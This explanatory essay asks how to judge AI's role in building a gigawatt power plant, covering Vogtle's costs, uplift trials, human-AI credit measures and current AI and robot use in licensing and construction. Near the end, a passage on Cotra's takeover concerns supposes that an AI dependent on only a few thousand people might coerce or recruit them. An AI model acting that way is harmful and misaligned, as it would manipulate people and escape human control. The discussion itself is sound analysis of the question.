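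Vogtle's owners expected to spend $14 billion and finish by 2017. The final cost was nearly $35 billion, according to the Associated Press calculation in WABE's *A second new nuclear reactor is completed Georgia*. That total includes $3.7 billion that Westinghouse paid to leave the project. According to Shirvan, the project had spent about $2,500 per kilowatt before anyone poured the first concrete for the reactor buildings. That is more than twice EIA's estimate for an entire gas plant of the same capacity.

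*Evaluating Labor Needs for Fleet-Scale Deployments* (Stewart, Wilkinson and Krellenstein, 2026) estimates that Vogtle took more than 150 million hours of labour, extrapolating from the 60 million that Georgia Power reported for 2015 to 2018. ENR reported 6.9 million hours for the first half of 2016, which is consistent with Georgia Power's figure. At 2,000 hours a year, 150 million hours is 75,000 person-years, or about 34,000 per gigawatt. Roughly half was direct construction work, and the rest included supervision, engineering and quality control. An earlier engineering estimate for a reactor of this type implies about 35 million hours, less than half the estimate for each Vogtle reactor.

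The costs in EIA's table set an upper limit on the labour hours for gas and solar, which the table doesn't give. In one of Stewart and colleagues' reactor estimates, site labour costs about $52 an hour. At that rate, the full cost of a gigawatt of gas would buy 20 million hours of site labour, or about 10,000 person-years, and the full cost of a gigawatt of solar would buy 29 million hours, or about 14,000 person-years. The real numbers must be much lower, since much of the money goes on equipment.

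Splitting the gigawatt into smaller reactors would not reduce the work. In Stewart and colleagues' model, a 290-megawatt reactor needs nearly twice as much direct labour per gigawatt as an AP1000, even after builders have gained experience from ten plants. No plant of either small design they modelled has been completed, so these estimates can't be checked against a real one.

Building a gigawatt of nuclear power is also much harder for a country's first builder than for later ones, which have more experience to draw on. The U.S. Department of Energy estimates that Unit 4 was about 20% cheaper to build than Unit 3. Spangler and colleagues found that builders of China's second series of AP1000-type reactors reached construction milestones in 48% less time on average than builders of the first, although most of the second series was still unfinished at the time.

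### What sets the schedule

The work in these stages falls into three kinds. The first is deciding and designing, which includes choosing a site, planning the finances, engineering the plant and setting the schedule. The second is physical labour, both in factories and on site. The third is getting permission or trust from other people, such as a lender, a zoning board, a grid operator or a safety inspector.

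How soon a new gas plant can be built now depends mainly on when its turbine arrives. EIA assumes that a combined-cycle plant takes three years and could start up by 2028, which is plausible only for a developer who already has a turbine on order. The delay comes from physical labour in the turbine manufacturer's factory, so even a brilliant plant design would do little to shorten it. Paying the manufacturer more might help, and a Siemens Energy executive told S&P Global that customers were willing to pay extra for faster delivery.

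For solar, permission usually takes longer than construction. The American Public Power Association puts the median time to get a signed grid agreement at well over three years, while EIA allows two years to build the solar farm. That median covers every kind of plant, so a particular solar farm could take more or less time. A developer can avoid some of the wait by supplying a nearby customer directly, but states generally require separate approval for that.

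At Vogtle the three kinds of work delayed one another. Construction took about 130 months from the first reactor concrete, and a 2006 plan for the AP1000 had allowed 42. Shirvan estimates how much time the next American project could save by avoiding each of Vogtle's problems:

- 30 months by using people who have built the design before;
- 28 months by not having to amend the licence so often;
- 19 months by starting with a complete design;
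- 12 months by getting parts on time and redoing less work;
- 10 months by not losing the main contractor, as Vogtle did when Westinghouse went bankrupt in 2017.

Shirvan adds 13 months for general learning. The delays overlapped, so the savings can't simply be added together, and Shirvan expects the next pair of reactors to take about 80 months. Inexperienced labour caused the most delay by this estimate, with licensing close behind. But the incomplete design caused many of the licence amendments, so better design work would have saved more than 19 months.

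*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, a broader study of American reactors by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, also found large costs away from the reactor itself. It attributes over half of the rise in costs to "soft" factors such as the supervision of workers on site. Coordinating thousands of people is part of what makes nuclear plants expensive.

### Checking that the gigawatt is there

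To check a plant's capacity, engineers run it at full power and read the meter where it joins the grid. The result depends on whether they agreed to measure gross or net output. Gross output is all the power the generators produce, and net output is what remains after the plant has run its own pumps, fans and other equipment. A plant with a gross output of exactly one gigawatt would therefore fail a test that required one gigawatt net. An AP1000 reactor would pass, because its net output is 1,117 megawatts, according to NucNet.

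Temperature, humidity and air pressure also affect how much power a gas turbine can produce, so the people running a performance test have to agree on standard conditions or correct for the day's weather. Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to the alternating current that the grid uses. EIA's *Cost and Performance Characteristics of New Generating Technologies* (2023) counts only the alternating current available to the grid. Adding up the ratings printed on the panels could give a different total.

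Estimating how much energy a plant will deliver in a year requires its capacity factor, which none of these checks measures. The capacity factor is the energy a plant actually produces divided by what it would produce at full power all the time. A one-gigawatt plant running at full power all year would produce 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours (1 million kilowatts × 8,760 hours).

Westinghouse's *AP1000 by the Numbers* says the world's AP1000s have been producing electricity more than 93% of the time. At that rate, a one-gigawatt nuclear plant that runs at full power whenever it is on would deliver about 8.1 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

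Solar's capacity factor can be estimated from national totals. According to EIA figures relayed in the National Association of Manufacturers' *EIA* (2026), American solar farms generated 290 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, and almost 70 gigawatts of planned additions would increase their capacity by 49%. Existing capacity is therefore about 143 gigawatts. Running at full power all year, it would produce about 1,250 billion kilowatt-hours, so the capacity factor is 23%. The true figure is a little higher because some of those farms opened partway through the year. At 25%, a gigawatt of solar delivers about 2.2 billion kilowatt-hours a year.

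Matching the nuclear plant's yearly energy would take about 3.7 gigawatts of solar. At EIA's prices, that would cost around $5.5 billion, compared with $8.3 billion for a gigawatt of nuclear, but the solar farms would supply no power at night without batteries. If the average home uses 1,200 watts, a gigawatt of nuclear supplies about 775,000 homes and a gigawatt of solar about 208,000.

The two also differ in whether a partly built plant can produce power. EIA's standard solar farm is 150 megawatts, so a gigawatt takes nearly seven of them, and each can start selling power while crews build the next. A reactor delivers no electricity until almost everything is in place. Construction of two AP1000s at V.C. Summer in South Carolina began in 2013, the same year as Vogtle's. The owners stopped work in 2017 after large cost overruns, and neither reactor has produced any power.

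## If people build the plant with AI's help, what has the AI shown?

For now, any one-gigawatt plant that AI helps to build will also require a great many people. To judge what the AI contributed, it helps to imagine the same project without the AI, and then without the people. Losing one can set the project back much more than losing the other.

### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

In Cotra's farming example, the harvest would fall to zero without farmers. She adds in Planned Obsolescence that yields would probably also fall by well over 90% if farmers gave up their machines and worked like medieval peasants.

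Cotra defines three thresholds for how far a sector of the economy has moved away from depending entirely on people:

- Adequacy is the first point at which machines alone produce any output in the sector. Removing the people would still be a catastrophe, but some output would continue.
- Parity is the first point at which removing the AI would cost the sector more output than removing the people. People may still be much better at many important parts of the work.
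- Supremacy is the first point at which removing the people would raise output, as in chess. A person teamed with a chess program can draw against another program by accepting the program's advice on every move, but contributes nothing by doing so.

It would be easy to miss the point at which AI was first able to build the plant without people. Cotra notes that nobody would bother to hand AI research over to systems that could only just manage it, and a developer with billions of dollars at stake has even less reason to hand over a power plant. Someone would probably have to run a trial on purpose. Without a trial, it can be hard to judge what AI could do alone, as it is in AI research. In 2026, Cotra thought that AI agents clearly raised productivity at AI companies but would probably get stuck within weeks if no human could do any of the research. She also thought it possible that tens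 of thousands of agents, left to write bad code for years, would make a little progress.

### A worked example

The loss from removing a contributor is the share of output that disappears with it:

loss = 1 − (output without the contributor ÷ output with both)

For a single plant, output can mean building speed. A team that finishes a one-gigawatt plant in three years has an output of a third of a gigawatt per year, and a team that never finishes has an output of zero.

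The times in this table are invented. In every row, people and AI working together finish the plant in three years.

| Stage | People alone | AI alone | Loss from removing the AI | Loss from removing the people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 3.3 years | Never | 9% | 100% |
| Adequacy | Not needed | 30 years | Not needed | 90% |
| Past parity | 10 years | 6 years | 70% | 50% |
| Supremacy | Not needed | 2.5 years | Not needed | −20% |

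In the "today" row, people alone build at 3 ÷ 3.3, or 91%, of the joint speed, so removing the AI lowers the speed by 9%. Adequacy and supremacy depend only on how the AI alone compares with the joint team, so those rows don't need a time for people alone. The loss under supremacy is negative because the AI would build 20% faster without the people.

Keeping the joint time at three years makes the arithmetic easy, but it makes people seem to get slower as AI improves. More likely, people alone would still need 3.3 years and the joint team would get faster. If the joint team finished in one year, removing the AI would again slow the work by about 70%.

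The two losses add up to 109% in the "today" row and 120% in the "past parity" row. They would add up to 100% if the people and the AI worked independently, for example by building separate solar farms side by side. The total is higher when each makes the other more productive, because some of the output is lost whichever of them leaves and so counts towards both losses. The total can be below 100% when they duplicate each other's work or get in each other's way. A 9% loss from removing the AI therefore doesn't mean that removing the people would reduce output by 91%.

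Cotra earlier used a stricter standard than parity, defining the full automation of AI research as the point at which a leading company could fire all its technical staff and its progress would slow by less than 25%. By the equivalent standard, the AI in the invented example would have to finish the plant alone in under four years.

The size of a removal loss also depends on how long people have to adapt. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears while the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity might take decades to restart the factories because so much of the knowledge is unwritten. The immediate loss would be close to total, even though other people could eventually learn the work. Similarly, if engineers relied on AI to design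 power plants for 20 years and forgot how to do it themselves, removing the AI would cause a larger loss even if the AI had never improved.

### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, is a way to divide credit so that the shares always add up to 100%. Each contributor's credit is the output it adds when it joins the project, averaged over every possible order in which the contributors could join one at a time.

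If only people and an AI take part, they can arrive in two orders. In the "today" row, an AI that arrives first adds nothing, because it can't build the plant alone. If it arrives second, it adds the last 9% of the speed. Its share is the average of the two, about 4.5%, and the people get the other 95.5%. Past parity, the AI adds 50% if it arrives first and 70% if it arrives second, so its share is 60%.

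These shares don't show whether the AI can do anything alone. Suppose that farmers without machines could produce 10% of today's harvest. Machines would add 0% without the farmers and 90% once the farmers were there, so they get the average, 45%, as their share of the credit. Now suppose that an AI with its own robots builds 45% of a solar farm while people build the rest separately. The AI's share is also 45%, but unlike the farmers' machines, it could keep working without people.

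The method can also credit people when they slow a project down. In the "supremacy" row, if people alone would take ten years, they add 30% when counted first and subtract 20% when counted second. Their share of the credit is the average, 5%, although the AI would have finished the plant sooner without them.

The AI's share of the credit also depends on how we count contributors. If a project can't proceed without both the AI and the people, each gets half the credit. If we count the people as two groups, a construction crew and a grid operator, and the project needs both, the AI's share falls to a third, even though the AI and the plant are the same. The time an AI would take to do the project alone is a better measure of what it can do than its share of the credit.

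### How researchers measure uplift

If people and an AI build the plant together, we learn only how long the joint team took. Measuring uplift, or how much the AI helped, requires a comparison with people working alone, and measuring autonomy requires a run in which the AI works alone. Building three identical power plants is impractical, so researchers make these comparisons on smaller tasks.

Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial, in which they decide by chance who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results. Without randomisation, a firm that builds faster after adopting AI might simply have been better run. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns that AI trials can still go wrong if people in the group without AI secretly use it, teammates share what they learned from it, or the developer updates the model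 halfway through. Planners in a power-plant office constantly pass work to one another, so it would make more sense to randomise whole teams than individuals.

According to the same guidelines, organisations use "uplift" inconsistently. Some researchers mean any improvement in human performance from access to AI, the UK AI Safety Institute has used the word for help that AI might give to bad actors, and OpenAI has occasionally used it for the improvement from one model to the next. Even in the ordinary sense, the word suggests a positive effect, which AI does not always have.

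A trial by METR in early 2025 found that AI slowed experienced software developers down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks that they wanted to do, averaging two hours each, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, the developers could use any tool or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

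Tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected to save 24% of their time and still believed afterwards that they had saved 20%. Outside experts in economics had predicted savings of 39%, and those in machine learning 38%. METR's measure is the worked example's loss from removing the AI with the sign reversed, so the loss here was −19%.

The trial is now mainly of historical interest because its models are far behind current ones. It was also small, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer, and it covered experts working on large projects they already knew well. The gap between the developers' impressions and their measured times is the more lasting finding, and it is a reason to be careful when a power company's staff say that AI has halved their planning time.

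In August 2025, METR began a second trial, which had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and over 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they came to distrust its results. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included a 9% slowdown.

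The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. METR (2026) therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the measured one. A trial on power plants would have the same problem, because as AI becomes more useful to engineers, it will be harder to find any who will work without it to provide a comparison.

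One way around the problem is to give everyone AI and vary the model. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly given one of two Anthropic models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5, and had eight hours to make a program for training AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures how much better one assistant is than another, but not what either adds to a person working alone, so it can't be used to fill in the "people alone" column of the worked example.

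Surveys are cheaper, but they rely on people's impressions. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. Their median answers were that it made them three times as fast but only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording of the question. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes some unimportant tasks so quick that people start doing them. For example, a researcher might build an interactive chart that would have taken days by hand but that the project hardly needs. METR's staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group, perhaps because they knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been.

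### Faster tasks and finished projects

Uplift on one task can be much larger than uplift on the whole project. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports on a study by MIT and Wharton School researchers of more than 100,000 developers. AI agents that worked alongside developers raised lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. The researchers blamed human bottlenecks later in the process.

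*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) found one such bottleneck in data from 718 firms. AI agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more of the code needed revision, so the gains did not fully reach the firms' output.

Power plants have even more steps that AI office work cannot shorten. Suppose design and paperwork take 0.6 of the 3.3 years that people alone need in the worked example, and nothing else can proceed during that time. An AI that doubled the speed of that work would cut the total to three years. The engineers would see a twofold uplift, but the loss from removing the AI would be only 9%. If the turbine wasn't due for another five years, the AI might not make the plant open any sooner.

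The plant's opening date is a poor measure of an AI's engineering ability. Even a mediocre design might save a year if it happened to avoid a slow permit.

### Testing people and AI as a team

In *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025) argue against concentrating on what AI does alone and for "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve a task together. They argue that such tests can be harder and more realistic than existing ones, and can directly measure qualities such as helpfulness. They also hope to steer developers towards AI that assists people instead of replacing them.

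*AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar case. They point out that tests of whether AI could help someone build a biological weapon already test a human-AI team, and that studying the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger. They accept that a self-driving car needs to be tested on its own, but say such a test answers a different question.

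Some evidence supports their argument by showing that the best worker is not always the best assistant. *CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) had AI models do seven realistic work tasks themselves and also write advice for a weaker model doing the same tasks. On five of the seven tasks, the model that did best alone did not give the best advice. On three, the weaker model did better with no advice than with advice from any of the other models. People might respond to the advice differently than the weaker model did. But the result suggests that an AI capable of designing a substation alone could still be a poor assistant to the engineers designing one.

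A team score on the power-plant test doesn't show who did the work. An expert with a weak AI and a novice with a strong one could get the same score. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, and call people's skill at working with AI a particularly important confounding variable. If a utility with excellent engineers builds a plant quickly, its success may be due more to the engineers than to the AI they used.

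A team score is much more useful alongside scores for each side alone. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game*, which describes Haupt and Brynjolfsson's project, writes performance as Y = f(K, L), where K is the AI's computing budget and L is minutes of human time. It recommends reporting three results:

- f(0, L), for people alone;
- f(K, 0), for AI alone;
- f(K, L), for both together.

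These three quantities are needed to calculate the removal losses. The project also proposes measuring how much each extra minute of human time changes performance. If an AI had reached supremacy, extra human time would lower performance.

Kulveit and colleagues suggest a similar first experiment that uses real software problems to compare people working alone, AI working alone, and the two working together, either in real time or by handing work back and forth. It would cost more than an ordinary benchmark because it needs paid participants. The researchers suggest using simulated users in early trials, but warn that these probably show less fatigue and bias than real people do.

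*CentaurEval* (2025) made such a comparison for coding. Software engineers working alone solved 20% of the benchmark's problems, AI alone solved none, and the two together solved 30%. Removing the AI therefore reduced the number of problems solved by a third. The benchmark's designers deliberately chose problems that AI could hardly solve alone, so AI's score of zero is weak evidence about coding in general.

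With partial credit for unfinished solutions, the engineers scored 34%, the AI 19% and the team 51%. Removing the AI still lowered the team's score by about a third, but removing the people lowered it by 63% instead of 100%. Whether an AI appears to have reached adequacy can therefore depend on the scoring rule. The same would be true of power plants, since a partly built solar farm can sell electricity, unlike a partly built reactor.

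### People who follow an AI's instructions

Credit for the plant is hardest to assign when people do the physical work under an AI's direction. Suppose an AI designs a solar farm and then tells a crew wearing cameras and earpieces where to dig and which cables to connect.

There is a good argument for giving the AI credit for the engineering and management. People say that an architect or a construction manager built a power station even if neither did any of the manual labor. If the AI chose the site, solved the problems that came up and coordinated the whole job, it did the same work they would have done.

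The objection is that the crew may be supplying much of the expertise as well as the labor. An experienced electrician told to "connect the inverter" already knows how to do it, which mistakes to avoid and when the instruction makes no sense. The plant could therefore be wired well even if the AI knows very little about wiring.

Changing the crew would help to settle this. If the workers had never been on a building site, the AI would have to supply the knowledge, and removing the AI might stop the project. A veteran crew might carry on almost as before without it. Even if the AI gave identical instructions in both cases, the project with novices would be much better evidence of what the AI knew. It would also be useful to have a human manager direct a crew through the earpieces and compare how long it took with the time taken by a crew the AI directed.

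Even novices would contribute skills that the AI had not shown. Lee notes that robots have difficulty picking something up without crushing it because they have to apply just the right force, while the human hand has a great many touch sensors. A person told to "tighten that bolt" works out the grip and the pressure without further help. A plant built by people following the AI's directions would therefore be strong evidence of the AI's planning and practical knowledge, but weak evidence that it could control robots well enough to do the same job.

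The crew can also refuse to follow the AI's instructions. Lee doubts that people would accept a society in which an AI told them exactly what to do, and hopes they wouldn't. On a building site, a worker who ignores a dangerous instruction has corrected the AI's mistake. To credit the AI with running the project, we would need to know how often people overruled it and what would have happened if they hadn't.

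Cotra suggests that human labour directed by AI could be a milestone on the way to self-sufficient AI. She asks whether an AI population might need only a thousand people, doing unskilled work with cameras on their heads and instructions in their ears. Lee agrees that an AI could run a society through such people well before robots could replace them, but he thinks it would take tens of millions.

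Cotra replies that she is also imagining millions of robots, with a few thousand people doing the odd jobs that the robots can't. Lee still thinks the number is far too low, because the odd jobs are spread all over the world. Someone has to be at a particular mine in Chile when its machinery needs work that only a person can do, and someone else has to climb a telephone pole to replace a cable. He also argues that if an AI needed only a thousand people, it could use unreliable robots instead and keep replacing them.

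Neither of them has a detailed count of the people today's AI systems depend on. Cotra guesses tens of millions, and she would like researchers to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. The number matters for her work on AI takeover because an AI that needed only a few hundred or a few thousand people might be able to coerce or recruit them.

A similar count would be much easier to make for one power plant. At Vogtle's rate of about 34,000 person-years per gigawatt, an AI that took over all the supervision, engineering and other indirect work would still need about 17,000 person-years of directed labour. Lee expects machines to take over 95 to 99% of many physical jobs while people do the rest. If machines did 99% of all the work on a plant like Vogtle, people would still have to do about 340 person-years per gigawatt. If the machines couldn't do any of that remaining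 work, removing the people would still cause a 100% loss.

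## What does AI do in power-plant projects today?

Companies and government agencies now use AI at several stages of a power-plant project, mostly to handle documents and do repetitive outdoor work. People still check the documents, supply the machines and make the decisions. No builder of a power plant of any size appears to have said that AI or robots did most of the work, although scientists planning one Chinese dam promised something close to it.

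### Writing a licence application

In March 2026, the Department of Energy (2026) announced the clearest result so far in permitting. The company Everstar used its AI tool, Gordian, to turn a preliminary safety analysis for a high-temperature gas reactor into part of an NRC licence application. The tool produced 208 pages in one day, a job that usually takes a team four to six weeks. It also listed the missing information.

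An expert then checked the text for accuracy, gaps and consistency. Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026) reports that the expert thought it was about what one would expect of a "Revision 0 document", a first version that engineers expect to revise.

The time saving is large, but the AI drafted only one chapter and started from an existing safety analysis. The one day doesn't include the expert's checking, and the four to six weeks is a typical figure, since no second team did the same job by hand. The reactor was a generic design with no site or customer, so the trial doesn't show how the NRC would respond to a real application written this way.

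Idaho National Laboratory, a federal centre for nuclear research, is working with Microsoft on a similar tool. Idaho National Laboratory (2025) says the tool will generate the engineering and safety reports that applicants submit for construction permits and operating licences. Slides on the NRC's website list the tool's pilot projects, which include a licence renewal for a small reactor at Idaho State University and a safety analysis for a site where companies will test microreactors.

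The Department of Energy also cites a study that forecasts AI could cut both writing time and regulatory review time by as much as half, a much smaller reduction than the Gordian result would suggest. Besides drafting, an application requires new analysis and many rounds of questions.

### Reviewing the application

The NRC uses AI in its own regulatory work. On its website, the agency has begun to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" to comply with a September 2026 executive order. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that both terms refer to the same technologies.

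One of the NRC's tools, SimplifAI, helps staff review power uprates, which are requests to run an existing reactor at higher power. Each review covers about 120 technical areas and involves 17 branches of the agency, which aims to finish in under a year. Nakanishi's *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews* describes how project managers use the tool to summarise an application and check that it contains the required parts. They can also ask it to sort the technical sections into three groups, using the agency's guidance on grading reviews, and to explain each choice. Technical reviewers are testing prompts that compare a new application with earlier ones and with the NRC's past questions.

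Nakanishi, a branch chief at the NRC, says the tool must always assist a human reviewer. Staff choose the documents it works from, because it performs best on carefully selected material. Nakanishi gives no figure for time saved.

*AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews* (Dave, 2026) describes a more ambitious plan from Argonne National Laboratory. AI agents would act as go-betweens for the NRC and applicants, settling routine exchanges that now involve slow formal letters and audits. In an analysis of more than 1,200 documents from applications for advanced reactors, 95% of the exchanges between the NRC and applicants raised nothing that would have blocked the licence.

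Dave's current result is a review that takes 15 months and costs $28 million, compared with seven years and $500 million for the small-reactor company NuScale around 2020. This is a research result, and no reactor has obtained its licence this way. The figures also don't match well, since going from seven years to 15 months would cut the time by 82%, but Dave's conclusions give a saving of 65%.

The NRC has shortened its construction permit reviews by up to eight months, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Advancing Regulatory Efficiency* (2025). The report attributes this mainly to doing parts of the review in parallel, managing reviews better, and changing how the NRC worked with its safety advisory committee. The Alliance recommends AI as a further improvement but does not credit AI with the time already saved.

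### Sorting grid applications

PJM, which operates the grid in a large part of the eastern United States, uses HyperQ, an AI tool developed by Google's Tapestry project, to help review applications from new power plants. The tool flags sections of the documents that need a closer look, according to PJM (2026).

More than 800 projects applied in the first round of PJM's reformed process. PJM's *Over 700 New Generation Projects Accepted Into First Cycle* (2026) reports that 715 of them, totaling over 200 gigawatts, advanced to the study phase, which should take one to two years. PJM's staff still have to study each project extensively.

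PJM expects HyperQ to make the studies faster and plans to evaluate its effect during this first round. That effect will be hard to isolate because the same reform introduced deposits and strict deadlines to discourage speculative applications, and a shorter list of better projects would move faster even without AI.

Faster studies may also do little to get plants running. According to Energy-Storage.news' *PJM awards interconnection agreements to 23 BESS resources*, projects totalling about 46 gigawatts already had signed grid agreements, yet PJM connected only about 2.1 gigawatts of new capacity in 2025. At that rate, connecting them all would take about 22 years.

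### Robots on solar farms

Solar farms are the easiest plants for robots to help build because the work is repetitive. Maximo, a robot developed by the American power company AES, lifts panels into place and fastens them. In March 2026, Maximo robots finished installing 100 megawatts of panels at Bellefield, a California complex with a gigawatt of solar and a gigawatt of storage. That was a tenth of the complex's solar capacity.

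The company started with one robot at Bellefield and ended with four working in parallel. In PV Tech's *You're going to see a lot more of these* (2026), Nick Hegeman of Maximo says most earlier trials of such robots involved perhaps one machine and at most about 1,000 panels. Each Maximo robot now places 400 to 500 panels per shift and can place more than one per minute. The company says its crews install up to 24 panels per person per hour, nearly double the usual rate in the region. Together, these figures imply a crew of two or three people per robot.

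By the company's numbers, installing the 1.9 million panels in a gigawatt of solar would take about 79,000 person-hours with the robots, at 24 panels per person-hour, compared with roughly 150,000 by hand. That saves about 35 person-years, which would help a builder who can't find enough workers. The robots would also spare workers from lifting panels that weigh 75 to 100 pounds. But the labor saved is small for a project that costs about $1.5 billion.

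AES's *Maximo* gives a similar figure, up to 50% less installation time "on targeted scopes", meaning selected parts of the job. The robot also has controls that keep a person involved. An earlier version couldn't drive itself, and The Robot Report describes a tractor towing it along the rows.

Chinese builders use comparable machines. *Robots ease high-altitude construction in Xizang* (Daqiong and Zheng, 2026) describes four robots on a 300-megawatt solar farm more than 4,300 metres above sea level, where the thin air makes heavy lifting exhausting. The project manager says that each robot installs over 600 panels a day, about twice what people manage. The robots find their own way and position the panels, but workers operate them by remote control with support staff nearby, and more than 100 local villagers also worked on the site. The weather allows less than five months of construction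 a year, which is too short for four robots to place all the panels at that rate. Xinhua's *Robots help lay solar panels in China's Xinjiang* (2026) shows similar robots at another project, in Turpan.

Built Robotics, a company in San Francisco, automates an earlier step, driving the steel piles that hold up the panels. When the company launched its machine in 2023, it estimated that two people using the machine could install 300 piles a day, compared with 100 for a conventional team (pv magazine, 2023). Its newer system uses two driverless excavators, one to position each pile and the other to drive it in. They can work day and night as long as people bring them piles and fuel.

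Built Robotics' chief executive, Noah Ready-Campbell, says in ENR's *Blattner Picks Autonomous Pile Drivers From Built Robotics for Solar Projects* that the robots have done 2.5 times as much work in a week as traditional methods on some projects where they ran around the clock. Longer hours could explain the entire difference, since a machine running all 168 hours of the week would do 2.8 times as much as a crew working 60 hours at the same pace.

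The contractor Blattner signed a $75 million contract for more of these machines in July 2026. The Robot Report's *Blattner awards Built Robotics $75M contract for physical AI* (2026) says the two companies had already used them on seven solar projects with a total capacity of over one gigawatt. That figure is the capacity of the whole projects, and the robots may have driven only some of the piles. People or other machines still had to mount the panels, lay the cables and build the substations.

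### Software for building reactors

Nuclear construction is less repetitive and so less suited to robots, and much of the interest there is in software that coordinates people. The Nuclear Company, an American firm that wants to build fleets of large reactors, is developing a system called NOS (Nuclear Operating System) with the software company Palantir. It will pay Palantir about $100 million over five years, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Palantir, TNC to develop AI for nuclear builds*. Language models would review tens of thousands of documents, and AI agents would check on-site data from instruments and workers against the regulations.

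Software that detected a missing record on the day of the work might have prevented much of Vogtle's backlog of inspection records, but not the larger delays caused by inexperienced labour and an incomplete design.

So far, we can judge only what companies intend to achieve. World Nuclear News' *Companies partner on AI platform to speed up nuclear deployments* reports that the companies aim to make nuclear construction predictable, on time and on budget. The Nuclear Company has no finished reactor on which to test that. A later article, World Nuclear News' *The Nuclear Company launches nuclear-specific security platform*, still refers to the company's large reactor sites as future projects.

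Even if NOS works as planned, people will do the building. Latitude Media's *Why The Nuclear Company tapped Palantir for an Iron Man fix* describes NOS as a way to make electricians and welders more productive while they comply with strict American rules. In the power-plant test's terms, the companies are promising uplift and very little autonomy.

### Why a faster task may not shorten a project

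Many jobs on a building site happen at the same time, and some can't start until others finish. The critical path is the chain of dependent jobs that takes the longest. It determines when the project ends, so speeding up any other job doesn't finish the project sooner.

In a hypothetical solar project, a crew needs 12 months to drive the piles and mount the panels. Meanwhile, the local utility needs 20 months to build a substation and a power line. Once both are ready, engineers test the plant for two months, so it opens in month 22.

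Robots now cut the crew's work from twelve months to six. The plant still opens in month 22, because the finished panels can't deliver power until the substation is ready. The developer may save on wages, or could start the crew later and borrow for less time, but customers don't get electricity any sooner.

If the utility halved its work instead, the substation would be ready in month 10. The crew's work would then take longest, at 12 months, and the plant would open in month 14. If the robots also halved the crew's work, the plant would open in month 12, two months sooner, whereas they saved no time in the first project.

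This makes claims about speed hard to interpret without the rest of the schedule. Gordian's draft saved up to six weeks, which is less than 2% of the seven years Dave gives for NuScale. Savings on other chapters might not add to that, because different teams can write them in parallel. The NRC's eight-month saving probably mattered more to applicants, because it shortened the review itself.

Ready-Campbell makes a good case for using robots where delays are unpredictable. Each crew on a solar farm depends on the one before it, so if the pile drivers fall behind, everyone after them has to wait. A contractor could catch up by running robotic machines through the night, so robots might prevent a delay even on a project where they wouldn't have shortened the original schedule.

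### Has anyone built a plant mostly with robots?

The boldest plan was for the Yangqu hydropower station, on the Yellow River in western China. In 2022, scientists at Tsinghua University proposed using AI and construction robots to build its dam in two years with no human labour. South China Morning Post's *China's robot-built 3D-printed dam ready in 2 years* lists unmanned excavators, trucks, bulldozers, pavers and rollers, all controlled by an AI system. The machines would build the 590-foot dam in layers, as a 3D printer does, and send information about each finished layer back to the system.

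The plan still required people to mine the material, according to Tsinghua University's *China is using AI and 3D printing to build a 590-foot-tall dam*. The plan also covered only the dam, and a power station needs turbines and generators as well.

Yangqu has a capacity of 1.2 gigawatts, large enough to pass the simplest version of the power-plant test. Builders completed its main body on 31 May 2024, according to CGTN's *Yangqu hydropower station in NW China to begin operation by year end* (2024). By September, the construction company China Hydropower Fourth Bureau had lifted the rotors of all three generating units into place, which took 340 days from first to last. Seetao's *All rotors of the three units at Yangqu Hydropower Station* (2024) credits the company's management and a project department that planned the work and allocated the equipment, and doesn't mention AI. Unmanned machines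 may have laid much of the dam, but there is no good public evidence of how much, and people clearly did a lot of the work on the power station.

More recent Chinese projects have the same problem. *China's record-breaking Dashixia dam, built with the help of AI* (Bela) reports that this 247-metre dam in Xinjiang is the first of its type completed with "full-scale intelligent technology and construction", including unmanned equipment. That phrase could describe a site with a few driverless machines or one with hundreds.

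At Lianghekou, a pumped-storage project in Sichuan, an unmanned drilling rig made excavation over 30% more efficient and helped finish it three months early, according to the developers' figures in Water Power Magazine's *Lianghekou pumped storage project marks major construction milestones*. More than 500 workers also worked on site in shifts around the clock over the Spring Festival holiday, which may account for some of the three months.

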